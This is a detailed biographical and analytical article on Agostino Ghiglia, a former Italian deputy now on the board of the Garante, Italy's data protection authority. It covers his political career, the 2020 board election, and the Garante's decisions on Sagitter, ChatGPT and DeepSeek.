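# Agostino Ghiglia: from Italian right-wing politics to the board of the privacy authority

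## Political career in Turin and the Chamber of Deputies, to 2020

Agostino Ghiglia is a right-wing politician from Turin and one of the four board members of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. He sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian Parliament, from 2001 to 2006 and again from 2008 to 2013, and then joined the regional government of Piedmont. Parliament elected him to the authority's board in July 2020. He still held the seat on 17 June 2026, when *Il commento di Agostino Ghiglia sul caso della chat sessiste in Atm* (Briotti, 2026) reported his remarks on a privacy case in Milan.

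The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, against public bodies and private companies, and it can ban a use of personal data or impose a fine. Its work in 2025 ranged from deepfakes and AI in schools to telemarketing, health data and the protection of workers, according to Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026). Decisions are made by a board of four members, whom Parliament elects for a single seven-year term, according to Edizioni Atlas' textbook page *Il Garante per la privacy*. Because the board polices the state as well as business, the law requires members who ensure independence and have proven experience in data protection, particularly in law or computing, according to a Parlamento italiano dossier. But the electors are party politicians, and they have tended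 to choose along party lines. When Parliament filled the previous board in 2012, Blitz quotidiano counted two members for the Democratic Party and two for Silvio Berlusconi's People of Freedom, and pointed out that one of the four, Antonello Soro, was a dermatologist. Ghiglia was therefore not the first board member with a party background. How long he had worked for one political camp, and how recently he had stopped, bears more directly on his independence.

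### From the Italian Social Movement to Fratelli d'Italia

Former supporters of Mussolini's regime founded the Italian Social Movement in 1946. Gagliardi's *Report case, Schlein and Conte* quotes Sigfrido Ranucci, presenter of the investigative television programme Report, as saying that Ghiglia came up through the movement's youth organisation, the Fronte della Gioventù. Ranucci was speaking as an opponent during a dispute with the Garante, but the article itself also describes Ghiglia as a former member of Alleanza Nazionale (AN), the party that succeeded the Social Movement in 1995.

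AN broke publicly with fascism and governed in coalition with Berlusconi. In 2008 AN and Berlusconi's camp ran for Parliament on a joint list, the People of Freedom (PdL), and in 2009 AN dissolved itself into a single party of that name. In December 2012 a group of PdL politicians, many of them from AN, left to found Fratelli d'Italia (FdI), the party that Giorgia Meloni leads and that has headed the Italian government since 2022. Ghiglia moved from AN to the PdL and then to FdI.

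The main source for Ghiglia's early offices is *Agostino Ghiglia*, a biography that the telecommunications conference 5G Italy put online after he had joined the Garante. It describes him as several times a city councillor and a regional councillor, and lists a seat on the board of Turin's health unit USL 1 and the vice-presidency of a consortium of municipalities around the city, but gives no dates for any of these offices. He has a law degree and a master's in health law, and he worked as a journalist and ran magazines and radio and television outlets.

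### Two terms in the Chamber

Ghiglia's first term was in the 14th legislature, from 2001 to 2006, when AN belonged to the governing majority. A debate on the details of an environment bill is one of the few places where his own position is clear.

On 5 February 2002 the Chamber debated article 3 of the bill, which funded programmes against air pollution, chiefly in large cities. The opposition thought the funding was far too small. Ermete Realacci of the centrist Margherita announced a vote against the article for that reason, and deputies from the Greens and the Left Democrats complained that the government was neglecting urban transport. The chair had already ruled an amendment by Fabrizio Vigni, a Left Democrat, out of order. According to the official summary in Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto sommario e stenografico* (2002), Ghiglia replied that Vigni's amendment had in any case paid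 too little attention to pollution from heating systems, and that municipalities bore the greatest responsibility for environmental choices. The Chamber then approved the article. Both points helped the government by shifting the argument from traffic and the national budget to heating and local government. Heating does contribute to winter smog in the Po valley, where Turin lies, so Ghiglia was doing more than supporting his party.

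Ghiglia also raised local matters in his written questions. In one published by the Chamber of Deputies, he asked the health and labour ministers about an electrician who had retired from Turin's Molinette hospital in 2003 and who, according to press reports, had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by breathing asbestos fibres.

After two years out of the Chamber, Ghiglia returned in the April 2008 election on the PdL list for Piedmont 1, the constituency that includes Turin. Voters could choose a list but not individual candidates, so his place on the list depended on the party leadership. Guido Crosetto, later one of FdI's founders, won a seat in the same constituency. The 16th legislature ran from 29 April 2008 to 14 March 2013, according to the Camera dei deputati's official entry for another Turin deputy, *Gianni Vernetti*.

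According to the 5G Italy biography, Ghiglia led his party's group on the environment committee and on the parliamentary inquiry into waste. The English text has "Parent Company", a mistranslation of *capogruppo* (group leader). A group leader speaks for the party and coordinates its members' votes. The environment committee is the Chamber's eighth standing committee and also handles public works. The waste inquiry is a joint body of deputies and senators with the investigative powers of a court under the constitution. The biography does not specify the legislature in which he held either role.

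Ghiglia took part in the committee's hearing of 10 November 2010. Stefania Prestigiacomo, environment minister in Berlusconi's government, had returned to answer questions that deputies had asked three weeks earlier. She told them that the government had set aside a billion euros against landslides and floods, that it was spending the money through agreements with the regions, and that Piedmont's agreement was almost ready. She rejected the charge that her ministry had been passive on waste, saying that the regions held the powers and that the government could not step in without a state of emergency. Her argument resembles Ghiglia's of 2002, with regions in place of municipalities. Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2010) lists him as one of two PdL deputies who spoke besides the minister, and he took the floor near the end. Realacci, still in opposition, was also there. The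 index entry shows Ghiglia's party and his presence, but little about his views.

By early January 2013 Ghiglia had moved to Fratelli d'Italia (FdI), founded only weeks before. A party statement on health care dated 7 January describes him as an FdI deputy (Fratelli d'Italia, 2013). On 14 January he organised a demonstration outside Turin's new Porta Susa railway station, which Mario Monti was there to open. Monti, an economist who had led a government of technocrats since November 2011, was campaigning for the general election six weeks later. The crowd shouted at him to hand over the money for the "Tav", the high-speed railway from Turin to Lyon.

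Ghiglia wanted that line built and complained about its funding, whereas most protests over it, especially in the Susa valley, have come from people who want to stop it. In the statement that Fratelli d'Italia (2013) issued the same day, he accused Monti's government of providing just 10 million of the 300 million euros that the previous infrastructure minister, Altero Matteoli, had assigned to works connected to the railway. He said that Monti's minister Corrado Passera had spent more than a year promising two billion euros for infrastructure, none of which had reached firms or citizens. He also suggested that the money spent on that day's police deployment would have done more good in the Susa valley. These figures are a campaigner's claims. The attack was also awkward because the PdL, the party he had just left, had kept Monti in office with its votes until December.

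### Piedmont's government and the year 2013

Ghiglia's term as a deputy ended with the legislature on 14 March 2013. Regione Piemonte (2013) appointed him to its government by a decree of 20 March as *assessore*, a regional minister, with responsibility for research, innovation, energy, communications technology, crafts, commerce and relations with companies in which the Region held shares. The regional council's act on his pay, Regione Piemonte's *Presa d'atto della nomina dell'Assessore esterno Agostino Ghiglia* (2013), describes him as an "external" minister, meaning that the president had brought him in from outside the council.

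His best-documented success in the job concerned installers of solar panels and other renewable-energy systems. New rules would have barred many of them from working after 1 August 2013 because they lacked the right qualification. In a statement on the Fratelli d'Italia website, Ghiglia announced a solution that treated vocational training or technical experience as equivalent to a degree. Existing installers could keep working, while newcomers would have to take a course. He said the solution benefited 80,000 installers across Italy, including 6,000 in Piedmont.

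According to the 5G Italy biography, he held political positions "until 2013". He was still in his regional post on 23 September of that year, when he proposed Regione Piemonte's *Deliberazione della Giunta Regionale 23 settembre 2013, n. 13-6388* (2013), which concerned a seat in the regional crafts commission. In June 2014 Regione Piemonte (2014) appointed a new government and gave most of his portfolios to Giuseppina De Santis. He left between those two dates, so the biography may be right about the regional post or may be off by some months.

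Ranucci gave a different span in remarks quoted by Gagliardi, calling Ghiglia a candidate "from 2013 to 2019". The two accounts are compatible, since a person can stand for election repeatedly without holding office. Ranucci did not name an election or constituency, and the article cites no election returns, so his remark is the article's only evidence of the candidacies.

A Fratelli d'Italia press release is stronger evidence against the impression that Ghiglia's political career ended in 2013. It calls him regional spokesman of "Fdi-An", a name the party began to use in the winter of 2013–14, so the release can't be earlier than that, although it has no visible date. In it, Ghiglia attacked a plan to compensate prisoners for poor conditions. He complained that the government was looking after criminals while prison officers earned modest wages and millions of Italians had no work or lived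 on small pensions. The biography's "until 2013" may refer only to public posts, which would exclude the role of party spokesman, but it is wrong as a statement about his political activity.

### Companies and the chair of 5T

Outside politics, Ghiglia founded or ran several small businesses, and according to the 5G Italy biography he held these roles until his election to the Garante. They included Nextrain, which provided vocational training, the business consultancy SINLO4B, and NeosTech, which sold "smart city" services to more than a hundred Italian municipalities. Future & Innovation did IT consultancy and worked on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, as did a Bulgarian company, AORNET. He was also involved in a mutual-aid society for health care and supplied IT services through Coopservice. This work gave him some relevant experience for a privacy regulator,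 since he knew the industry as a seller. He also had a law degree, but the biography lists no earlier work in data protection.

Ghiglia's last post before the Garante was chair of 5T, a publicly owned company that runs traffic and travel-information systems in Piedmont. The Region held 44 per cent of the company and managed it with the city of Turin and the wider metropolitan authority. The previous chair resigned in February 2020, and the other directors followed in May. Under the shareholders' agreement, the Region was next to choose a chair. Seven people submitted admissible applications, and on 27 June the regional government unanimously chose Ghiglia.

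Regione Piemonte's *Deliberazione della Giunta Regionale 27 giugno 2020, n. 1-1600* (2020) cites Ghiglia's experience of running companies, and the knowledge of publicly owned companies he had gained in earlier institutional posts, as grounds for choosing him. His political past was thus a formal part of his qualification. The president of the Region was now Alberto Cirio, who had served with him in the 2013 regional government as minister for education and tourism. The job was modestly paid. The Region proposed 28,250 euros a year for the whole board to share, with 30 per cent of it dependent on updating and carrying out the company's business plan.

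5T's shareholders were due to meet on 30 June, and Ghiglia resigned on 21 July, the month of his election to the Garante. Regione Piemonte's *Deliberazione della Giunta Regionale 25 settembre 2020, n. 29-2011* (2020) records that the Region chose Vincenzo Amich to replace him, this time for his expertise in transport, and that 5T's directors had not named a chair of their own. Amich was also an FdI politician, as Il Piccolo's *Enzo Amich è il nuovo presidente di 5T* (2020) reported. Ghiglia's biography describes him as a former president of the company; if the shareholders did confirm him in June, he held the position for three weeks.

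## How Parliament elected the four-member board in 2020

The Senate elected Ghiglia to the Garante's board on 14 July 2020, more than a year after the previous board's term had run out. The Democratic Party (PD) and the Five Star Movement (M5S) were governing together under Giuseppe Conte, and Ghiglia's party, Fratelli d'Italia, was in opposition. The way the two houses vote still allowed an opposition politician to win a seat.

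### The rules in article 153

Under article 153 of the Italian privacy code, the Chamber and the Senate each elect two members by limited vote, and the four then choose a president and a vice-president from among themselves. *A.S. 1460*, a September 2019 dossier by the Senate's research service, explains that the process starts with a public call for applications, which must appear on the websites of the two houses and the Garante at least sixty days before the election. Applications must arrive at least thirty days before the election, and the CVs go on the same sites. Parliament may elect only people who applied.

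The requirement of proven experience in data protection was added after the board was created. In 2012, Blitz Quotidiano pointed out that the law required members to be recognised experts in law or computing, and that the board had to include both. The later text makes data protection experience the main criterion, but Parliament can fill all four seats with lawyers.

During their single seven-year term, members may not practise a profession, give advice (even unpaid), hold elective office or work for any other public or private body. Members who break this ban lose their seats. The ban probably explains why Ghiglia gave up the chair of 5T a week after the vote. For two years after leaving, former members may not handle cases before the Garante. The president earns as much as the first president of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, and the other three members earn two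 thirds of that.

Under a limited vote, each deputy or senator writes only one name, although there are two seats to fill. A group with more than a third of the votes can therefore elect one member if it backs a single candidate. Suppose that 101 of 300 voting senators choose the same candidate. The other 199 can't shut that candidate out, because giving two rivals at least 101 votes each would take 202 votes. If every senator could write two names, the 199 could elect both members.

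The method protects a minority from a majority that would take every seat, but only if the minority agrees on a name in advance. If the 101 split 60 to 41 between two candidates, the other 199 can divide their votes 100 to 99 and take both seats. Every party therefore has a strong reason to settle the names before the vote.

### A year of postponements

The previous board took office on 19 June 2012 under Antonello Soro, so its term ended on 19 June 2019. According to a 2010 opinion of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, a board could stay on for at most sixty days after its term expired. As that limit approached with no election expected, the government issued a decree on 7 August that kept Soro and his three colleagues in place until 7 October at the latest, for routine business and urgent acts only. A Senate committee then voted unanimously to move the deadline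 to 31 December.

In the meantime, the League, Matteo Salvini's right-wing party, broke with M5S in August 2019, and M5S formed a new government with the PD in September, so the parties had to start their calculations again. A proposed amendment from December, in Senato della Repubblica's *Atto Senato 1586* (2019), would have changed the rules so that the president was chosen separately from the members, by 31 January 2020. Until then, the member elected with the highest percentage of votes in Parliament would have served as acting president. The proposal came to nothing, since the four members elected their own president in the summer of 2020.

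Manancourt (2020), in *"Data Privacy". Intervista ad Antonello Soro*, reported that the handover had slipped from June to December and then to 18 February, and that the February date was also in doubt. He blamed the changing balance of votes in Parliament. Soro (2020), in *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia*, presented the annual report on 23 June and reminded his audience that he had presented the previous one as the last of his term. By then, the old board was on its fourth extension, according to Vita in *Privacy, parla Antonello Soro. Sfide post Covid*.

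MediaLaws' *One Year of Work of the Italian Data Protection Authority* attributes the delay to the parties' difficulty in agreeing on names and to the pandemic lockdown. The lockdown began in March 2020, after Parliament had already missed three dates, so it can account for only the last few months of the delay, and the parties' disagreement explains the rest.

The authority kept working during the delay. Panetta (2020), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe, 7 Aug. 2020*, counted fines of 11.5, 27.8 and 18 million euros against three companies in the previous six months, and the caretaker board was in office for nearly all of that time. But its members no longer had a fixed term. They depended on repeated short extensions from the politicians they were supposed to supervise, which is a weak position for a regulator.

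### The ballots of 14 July

Camera dei deputati scheduled the Chamber's paper ballot for four in the afternoon, together with the election of two members of the communications regulator. The Senate chose Pasquale Stanzione and Ghiglia, and the Chamber chose Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Guido Scorza, as IAPP's *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members* reported. (IAPP is an international association of privacy professionals.)

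The vote counts come from Dario Parrini, a PD senator who cited them in November 2025 while arguing for a change in the law. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Report case, Privacy Guarantor President Stanzione* quotes him as saying Ghiglia received 123 votes in the Senate and Stanzione 121. In the Chamber, Scorza and Cerrina Feroni won with 237 and 209 votes, though it is uncertain who received which total. Parrini named Scorza first, which would give Scorza 237, but the article lists the matching percentages in the opposite order.

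None of the four reached 40 per cent of those entitled to vote, as Parrini complained. But low percentages are normal when each ballot carries one name, and these results weren't close. The Chamber had 630 members. If every deputy who did not vote for either winner had backed a single rival, that rival would have had 184 votes, 25 short of a seat. The Senate had about 320 members, which leaves fewer than 80 votes for anyone other than Stanzione and Ghiglia.

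Both houses vote on individuals by secret ballot, so nobody can trace the votes to parties. The totals nevertheless look like the result of an agreement. The League, Berlusconi's Forza Italia and FdI together held about two fifths of the seats in each house, enough to guarantee one board member in each if they agreed on a candidate. FdI alone had fewer than twenty senators, so at least a hundred of Ghiglia's 123 votes must have come from other parties.

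The new board met on 29 July with all four members present. It unanimously elected Stanzione president and Cerrina Feroni vice-president, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente*. IAPP had expected the presidency to go to Stanzione because of his seniority.

### Stanzione, Cerrina Feroni and Scorza

Pasquale Stanzione, born near Benevento in 1945, took his law degree in Naples in 1968 and held a chair in private law at the University of Salerno from 1980 to 2015, working mainly on comparative private law. His books include one on minors and fundamental rights and, well before he applied to the board, a 2004 book on Italy's then-new privacy legislation. Giorgia Meloni described him in 2025 as the PD's choice. On the board his subject has been the protection of fundamental rights, and as president he speaks for the authority. Stanzione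 (2021) said in *Tecnica, protezione dei dati e nuove vulnerabilità*, when presenting his first annual report, that the board had felt bound to honour the office Parliament had given it by serving citizens without distinction.

Ginevra Cerrina Feroni is a professor of Italian and comparative constitutional law at the University of Florence. Before 2020 she had worked for governments of different political leanings. She sat on the committee of experts on constitutional reform in 2013, and in August 2019 the environment minister appointed her to the national commission that assesses environmental impact. Womentech's *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni* adds that she has written columns for newspapers including *Il Dubbio* and *Il Giornale*, and that since June 2023 she has served on a committee at the prime minister's office that defines which public services every citizen must receive. Her fields at the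 Garante are privacy, fundamental rights and new technologies. She is linked to the League only by inference, because Ranucci, Report's presenter, said that one of the four members came from the League without saying who, and the other three were already linked to other parties.

Guido Scorza had the most direct experience of the subject. A lawyer and journalist, he taught the law of new technologies and privacy, and co-founded the law firm E-Lex in 2011. He then ran legal affairs for the government's digital transformation team and advised the innovation minister. He also represented Italy as a deputy on the governmental committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and took part in the Council of Europe's early work on regulating AI, according to Istat's *Scheda relatore/moderatore* (2024). He continued to work on technology law at the Garante. He was M5S's nominee,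 according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor secretary general resigns*. He has since resigned from what he called a job he had dreamed of for thirty years.

### Who nominated whom

At least one nomination in 2012 was documented. Blitz Quotidiano reported that week that the PD's deputies and senators had voted among themselves before the election and put Soro forward. VareseNews' *Authority* (2012) presented Giovanna Bianchi Clerici, who won 179 votes in the Chamber, as the candidate of the League and the People of Freedom, but Blitz counted her for the People of Freedom alone.

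The evidence for 2020 is weaker. The party labels quoted above for the four members all date from autumn 2025, more than five years after the vote, when the board was under attack and everyone who applied them had something to gain. Gagliardi reports that Meloni said the PD and M5S had chosen the board and could perhaps have chosen better. QdNapoli's *Scontro politico sul Garante della privacy* (2025) quotes a joking statement from her party, FdI, that it was always keen to dissolve any body the left had appointed. Ranucci, who wanted to show that the Ghiglia affair was FdI's problem, answered that the League and FdI each had a member.

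Together, these claims give one member from the governing parties and one from the opposition in each house: PD and FdI in the Senate, M5S and League in the Chamber. The limited vote tends to produce that split, and it fits the totals, so the party labels are probably right even though they come from hostile sources. Meloni's version is misleading because it leaves out the opposition's half. The label is more solid for Ghiglia than for the two professors because his own career in FdI also supports it.

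### The argument about party share-outs

Critics of the 2020 election had made much the same complaints eight years earlier. Blitz Quotidiano reported that two parties, Italia dei Valori and the Radicals, refused to take part in the Chamber's 2012 vote and called it a carve-up. A coalition of civil society groups complained to the head of state about party loyalty in the appointments and announced a legal challenge, according to VareseNews (2012). IAPP's *Parliament appoints new Garante board* (2012) reported criticism from social networks and the main press agencies that Parliament had held no public hearings and had picked people who were neither specialists in data protection nor part of the privacy community.

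In 2012, Parliament collected CVs from parties, associations and citizens and made them available to its members (Forum costituzionale, 2012). The later rules also put all the CVs online. But a public list of applicants doesn't show how the parties choose among them, and critics were still asking about that days before the 2020 vote. Blitz Quotidiano's *Autorità, Privacy e Comunicazioni* called for the parties to publish their shortlists and for parliamentary committees to question the candidates about their plans. The legal requirements described in the Senate dossier don't include such a hearing.

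The 2020 board was better qualified than the one elected in 2012. Blitz counted only two recognised legal experts among the four people elected in 2012: Licia Califano, a professor of constitutional law, and Augusta Iannini, a magistrate at the justice ministry. The other two were Soro, the dermatologist, and Bianchi Clerici, a journalist with a degree in oriental languages. All four members elected in 2020 had legal training. MediaLaws described them as "two law professors, one lawyer and a politician", the politician being Ghiglia.

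The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority* (2025) describes Ghiglia as a jurist, a former member of Parliament and a senior civil servant with experience in the public and private sectors. The offices listed in his own biography are political posts and seats on the boards of public bodies, which don't easily fit the description "senior civil servant". He does have a law degree and spent years selling IT services, and he was the only one of the four who had run technology businesses. Whether this amounts to proven experience in data protection depends on how strictly one reads the rule. Cerrina Feroni's published CV also lists no work in data protection before 2020, although she had a long career in the law of fundamental rights. Stanzione and Scorza satisfy the rule even on a strict reading.

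Progetto Winston Smith's policy brief *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy* (April 2026) criticises the board on different grounds, arguing that it has too many lawyers and that, without engineers or economists, it risks ordering remedies that are correct on paper but unworkable. On that view, replacing Ghiglia with a third law professor would have made matters worse.

The same brief defends election by Parliament. The GDPR allows it if the procedure is transparent, and in three judgments between 2010 and 2014 the EU's Court of Justice gave less weight to who appoints a regulator than to what protects it afterwards. In the last of them, against Hungary, the Court held that ending a regulator's term early violates its independence. A seven-year term without re-election offers some of that protection, because it outlasts the five-year legislature and members cannot seek a second term from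 the parties that chose them. They can still hope for a different post, which may matter more to a career politician than to a retired professor.

Parrini wants to raise the threshold so that each member needs three fifths of the vote, as Parliament's appointees to the Constitutional Court do. Constitutional lawyer Stefano Ceccanti made a similar proposal, while FdI's leader in the Senate, Lucio Malan, retorted that nobody had thought of it when the PD was in the majority. Two candidates can't both get three fifths when each voter writes one name, so Parliament would have to abandon the limited vote or hold a separate ballot for each seat. A minority of just over a third would then lose its guaranteed member, and any minority above two fifths would gain a veto over both seats. That would favour candidates whom both sides can accept. It could also prolong stalemates like that of 2019, since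 the parties took a year to agree even under the easier rule.

Soro's record is a reason not to judge members by their origins alone. He had been a PD deputy until he joined the authority, had no training in law or computing, and on paper was a worse choice than anyone elected in 2020. Yet Panetta, a privacy lawyer who had worked at the Garante, credited him with bringing the authority to full maturity. In 2025 Sandro Ruotolo, a member of the European Parliament for the PD, said that nobody had objected to the earlier presidents. Soro was from Ruotolo's own party, but the complaints of 2012 had indeed faded by the time Soro left.

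## His work on the board and his public statements on AI

As a deputy, Ghiglia signed his own questions in Parliament, but at the Garante he decides jointly with the rest of the board. The decisions discussed below list who attended but not how they voted, so his personal contribution shows mainly in the cases he presented as rapporteur and in his public remarks. Few of these cases or remarks concern AI. ChatGPT and DeepSeek, the two best-known AI cases of his time on the board, both had other rapporteurs, and he has commented on them only briefly.

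### How a case reaches the board

The Garante opens a case after a complaint or on its own initiative. Its permanent staff, who work under a secretary general, ask the company for information. If they suspect a violation, they send a formal notice, and the company can reply in writing and at a hearing. The secretary general adds observations to the file, the rapporteur presents the case to the other board members, and the board decides. The president, the rapporteur and the secretary general sign the decision. The company then has thirty days to challenge it in an ordinary court, or sixty if it is based abroad. In an emergency, the president can issue an order alone, and the board ratifies it afterwards.

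Ghiglia was rapporteur for decision no. 193 of 12 March 2026, which does not concern AI but documents almost all of these steps. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026) concerns Sagitter, a Milan company that tried to collect a debt from the wrong man. The real debtor had the same name and tax code. In February 2025 Sagitter told the man in writing that it had taken over the debt, and in March he disputed it. The company thought his letter was too generic to suggest mistaken identity and continued trying to collect. On 8 April it sent him a registered letter threatening legal action against his property, with copies to his wife, mother and siblings. The letter listed the properties and each relative's share in them.

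He complained to the Garante on 30 April. The staff asked Sagitter for information in May, sent the notice of violations in November and heard the company in February 2026. By then Sagitter had dropped its claim and told the relatives about the mistake.

Sagitter relied on "legitimate interest", one of the six grounds on which article 6 of the GDPR allows the use of personal data. It argued that the relatives were co-owners and that it was only fair to warn them of a seizure. The board accepted that co-owners have a lawful and specific interest in knowing, because Italian law obliges a creditor who seizes a share of jointly owned property to notify the other owners. But that duty arises when the seizure starts. Sagitter had not yet chosen a property to seize, and some of the people it wrote to were not co-owners of the same properties. The interest therefore did not meet the test's further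 requirement that it be "concrete and present".

The board found violations of article 6 and of article 5(1)(a), which requires lawful, fair and transparent use of data. It gave Sagitter three months to change its procedures for debtors who own property jointly. The published ruling leaves out one point, so it is unclear whether the board also imposed a fine.

The reasoning is careful, but it is hard to tell how much of it is Ghiglia's. At one point the text refers to assessments by "this department", which suggests the staff drafted at least part of it.

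### ChatGPT: the ban, the fine and the annulment

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards may also have been visible. After press reports, the Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 30 March Stanzione used the president's emergency power to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

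By then the inquiry had gone well beyond the bug. OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, and the Garante saw no legal basis for using that data to train the system. ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13. OpenAI took the chatbot offline in Italy, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI to address privacy concerns raised by Italian Data Protection Agency* (2023) reported.

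The board met OpenAI's management by video on 5 April and ratified Stanzione's order on 8 April. Three days later it set nine conditions for suspending the ban, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data and give users and non-users a way to object. It also had to let people have false statements about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer use its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to choose between consent and legitimate interest. It had to start asking users' ages at once and produce a plan for verifying them by 31 May. By 15 May, it had to run a campaign in the Italian media telling people that it had probably collected their data.

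Seven of the nine conditions were due by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and the Garante let the service return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

The fine came much later. The board adopted it on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December: 15 million euros, or about 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divides the sum into three parts:

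- 9 million euros for poor information to the public, the lack of age checks and the failure to show that OpenAI had settled on a legal basis before it started training;
- 5.68 million for failing to carry out the media campaign as ordered;
- 320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the March 2023 breach, which had potentially affected 440 users in Italy.

More than a third of the fine was therefore for a publicity campaign in which OpenAI placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The finding on training concerned only whether OpenAI could prove when it had chosen a legal basis, which is narrower than the size of the fine suggests. The board also ordered a new six-month information campaign. It left the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people, and other continuing practices, to the Irish data protection authority.

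OpenAI challenged the decision. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the entire decision. The deciding issue was which country's authority had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened its case and nine months before the fine.

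The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and that only continuing ones passed to Ireland. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed. Tribunale di Roma (2026) relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. The Garante replied that the opinion dealt with continuing violations, but the judge observed that it deals "mainly", not only, with those. The Garante's reading would also require a court to examine the violations before it could decide who was competent to examine them. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

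The ruling's most obvious weak point is that the opinion is not binding law, as the judge acknowledged. Her practical argument is stronger, because the Garante did split one case in two, keeping some violations and sending the rest to Dublin, and the one-stop shop exists to prevent such splits.

The judgment is a first-instance ruling, numbered 4153/2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not examine the other nine, so the court has not decided whether OpenAI broke the law in 2022 and 2023. She also did not annul the orders of spring 2023, which predate the Irish authority's role. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the fine as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind. Its claim that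 the ruling overturned "the substance" of the decision is misleading.

Ghiglia attended the meetings of 11 April 2023 and 2 November 2024, but he signed neither decision. Stanzione was rapporteur for the first and Cerrina Feroni for the second. The closest thing to a comment from Ghiglia at the time is a headline of 23 May 2023 in Key4biz, an Italian technology news site, in which he announced that a fact-finding inquiry into generative AI would start shortly.

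### DeepSeek: an order without a way to enforce it

The Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot on 28 January 2025, after the app had been downloaded millions of times within days. The companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the board ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

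All four members attended. Cerrina Feroni was rapporteur again, and she signed with Stanzione and the secretary general. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) first deals with the companies' main objection. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers services to people inside it, and the staff had found that the website still worked from Italy and that registered users could still log in. The board then found the following violations:

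- article 31, on cooperation with the authority, because the companies' reply did not explain what they did with the data;
- articles 12 to 14, on information to users, because the privacy policy was incomplete and only in English;
- article 6, because the policy did not give a legal basis for each use of data;
- article 32, on security, because DeepSeek stored the data in China;
- article 27, because the companies had not appointed a representative in the EU.

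The board added that the missing information made it hard for people to exercise their rights.

The board acted very fast, and its order shows signs of this. It dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued. It also calls the ban "definitive" while describing it as an urgent measure pending further investigation. But the board had a stronger claim to jurisdiction than it had with the OpenAI fine, because DeepSeek had no European establishment and there was no lead authority to defer to.

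Dataconomy (2025), in an Italian article that reads like a translation, reports Ghiglia as saying that DeepSeek's lack of cooperation had hindered discussions, and that citizens have a right to consent based on what a company does with their data. The first point matches the finding on article 31. The second is less precise than the law, because consent is only one of the six grounds in article 6 for processing data, and the board did not say that DeepSeek had to use it.

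DeepSeek's lack of an establishment made the order easier to justify but also hard to enforce. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that some months later DeepSeek was still available on the web and people who had already downloaded the app could still use it. The Garante had written to Aiip, an association of internet providers, to point out the violation, but the providers did nothing. The Garante could not demand a block, because Italian law obliges providers to block sites for piracy or illegal betting but not for breaches of privacy. It was considering asking the communications regulator for help or Parliament for a new law. In January it had announced that it "blocks" DeepSeek, but its review of 2025 (Garante Privacy, 2026) described the same decision more modestly as limiting the processing of Italian users' data.

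The board issued another order of this kind in October 2025, when it provisionally barred the company behind Clothoff, which produces fake nude images from real photographs, from processing personal data. It also warned an Italian start-up, Myndoor, that employers could not use its software to detect workers' stress from their messages, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*.

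### Ghiglia's views on AI and privacy

Ghiglia's clearest position on AI is opposition to mass surveillance. Key4biz used that phrase in the headlines of two June 2021 items about him, one on facial recognition and one on the EU's planned AI regulation. The board later addressed a related problem by suspending the facial recognition system at Milan's Linate airport, which kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive that the passengers could not control.

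He has also warned about more ordinary risks. In November 2021 he said health care was the sector worst hit by data breaches and called for better network protection. In June 2026 he said that people spend so much of their lives on devices that they have all become "data-persons", in remarks from Il Tempo that appear in Zazoom Social News' *Privacy Ghiglia GPDP* (2026). He wanted professional firms to map how personal data moves through their offices and to treat clients' and employees' data as if it were their own. He gave the example of a certified email sent to the wrong person.

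In the same remarks he called a person's financial situation a *dato particolare*, the term in Italian privacy law for the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Financial data is not one of them. Three months earlier, in the decision for which he was rapporteur, the board had classed the information about the Sagitter debt as ordinary data. He may only have meant that such data is delicate, which the board had also said in that decision.

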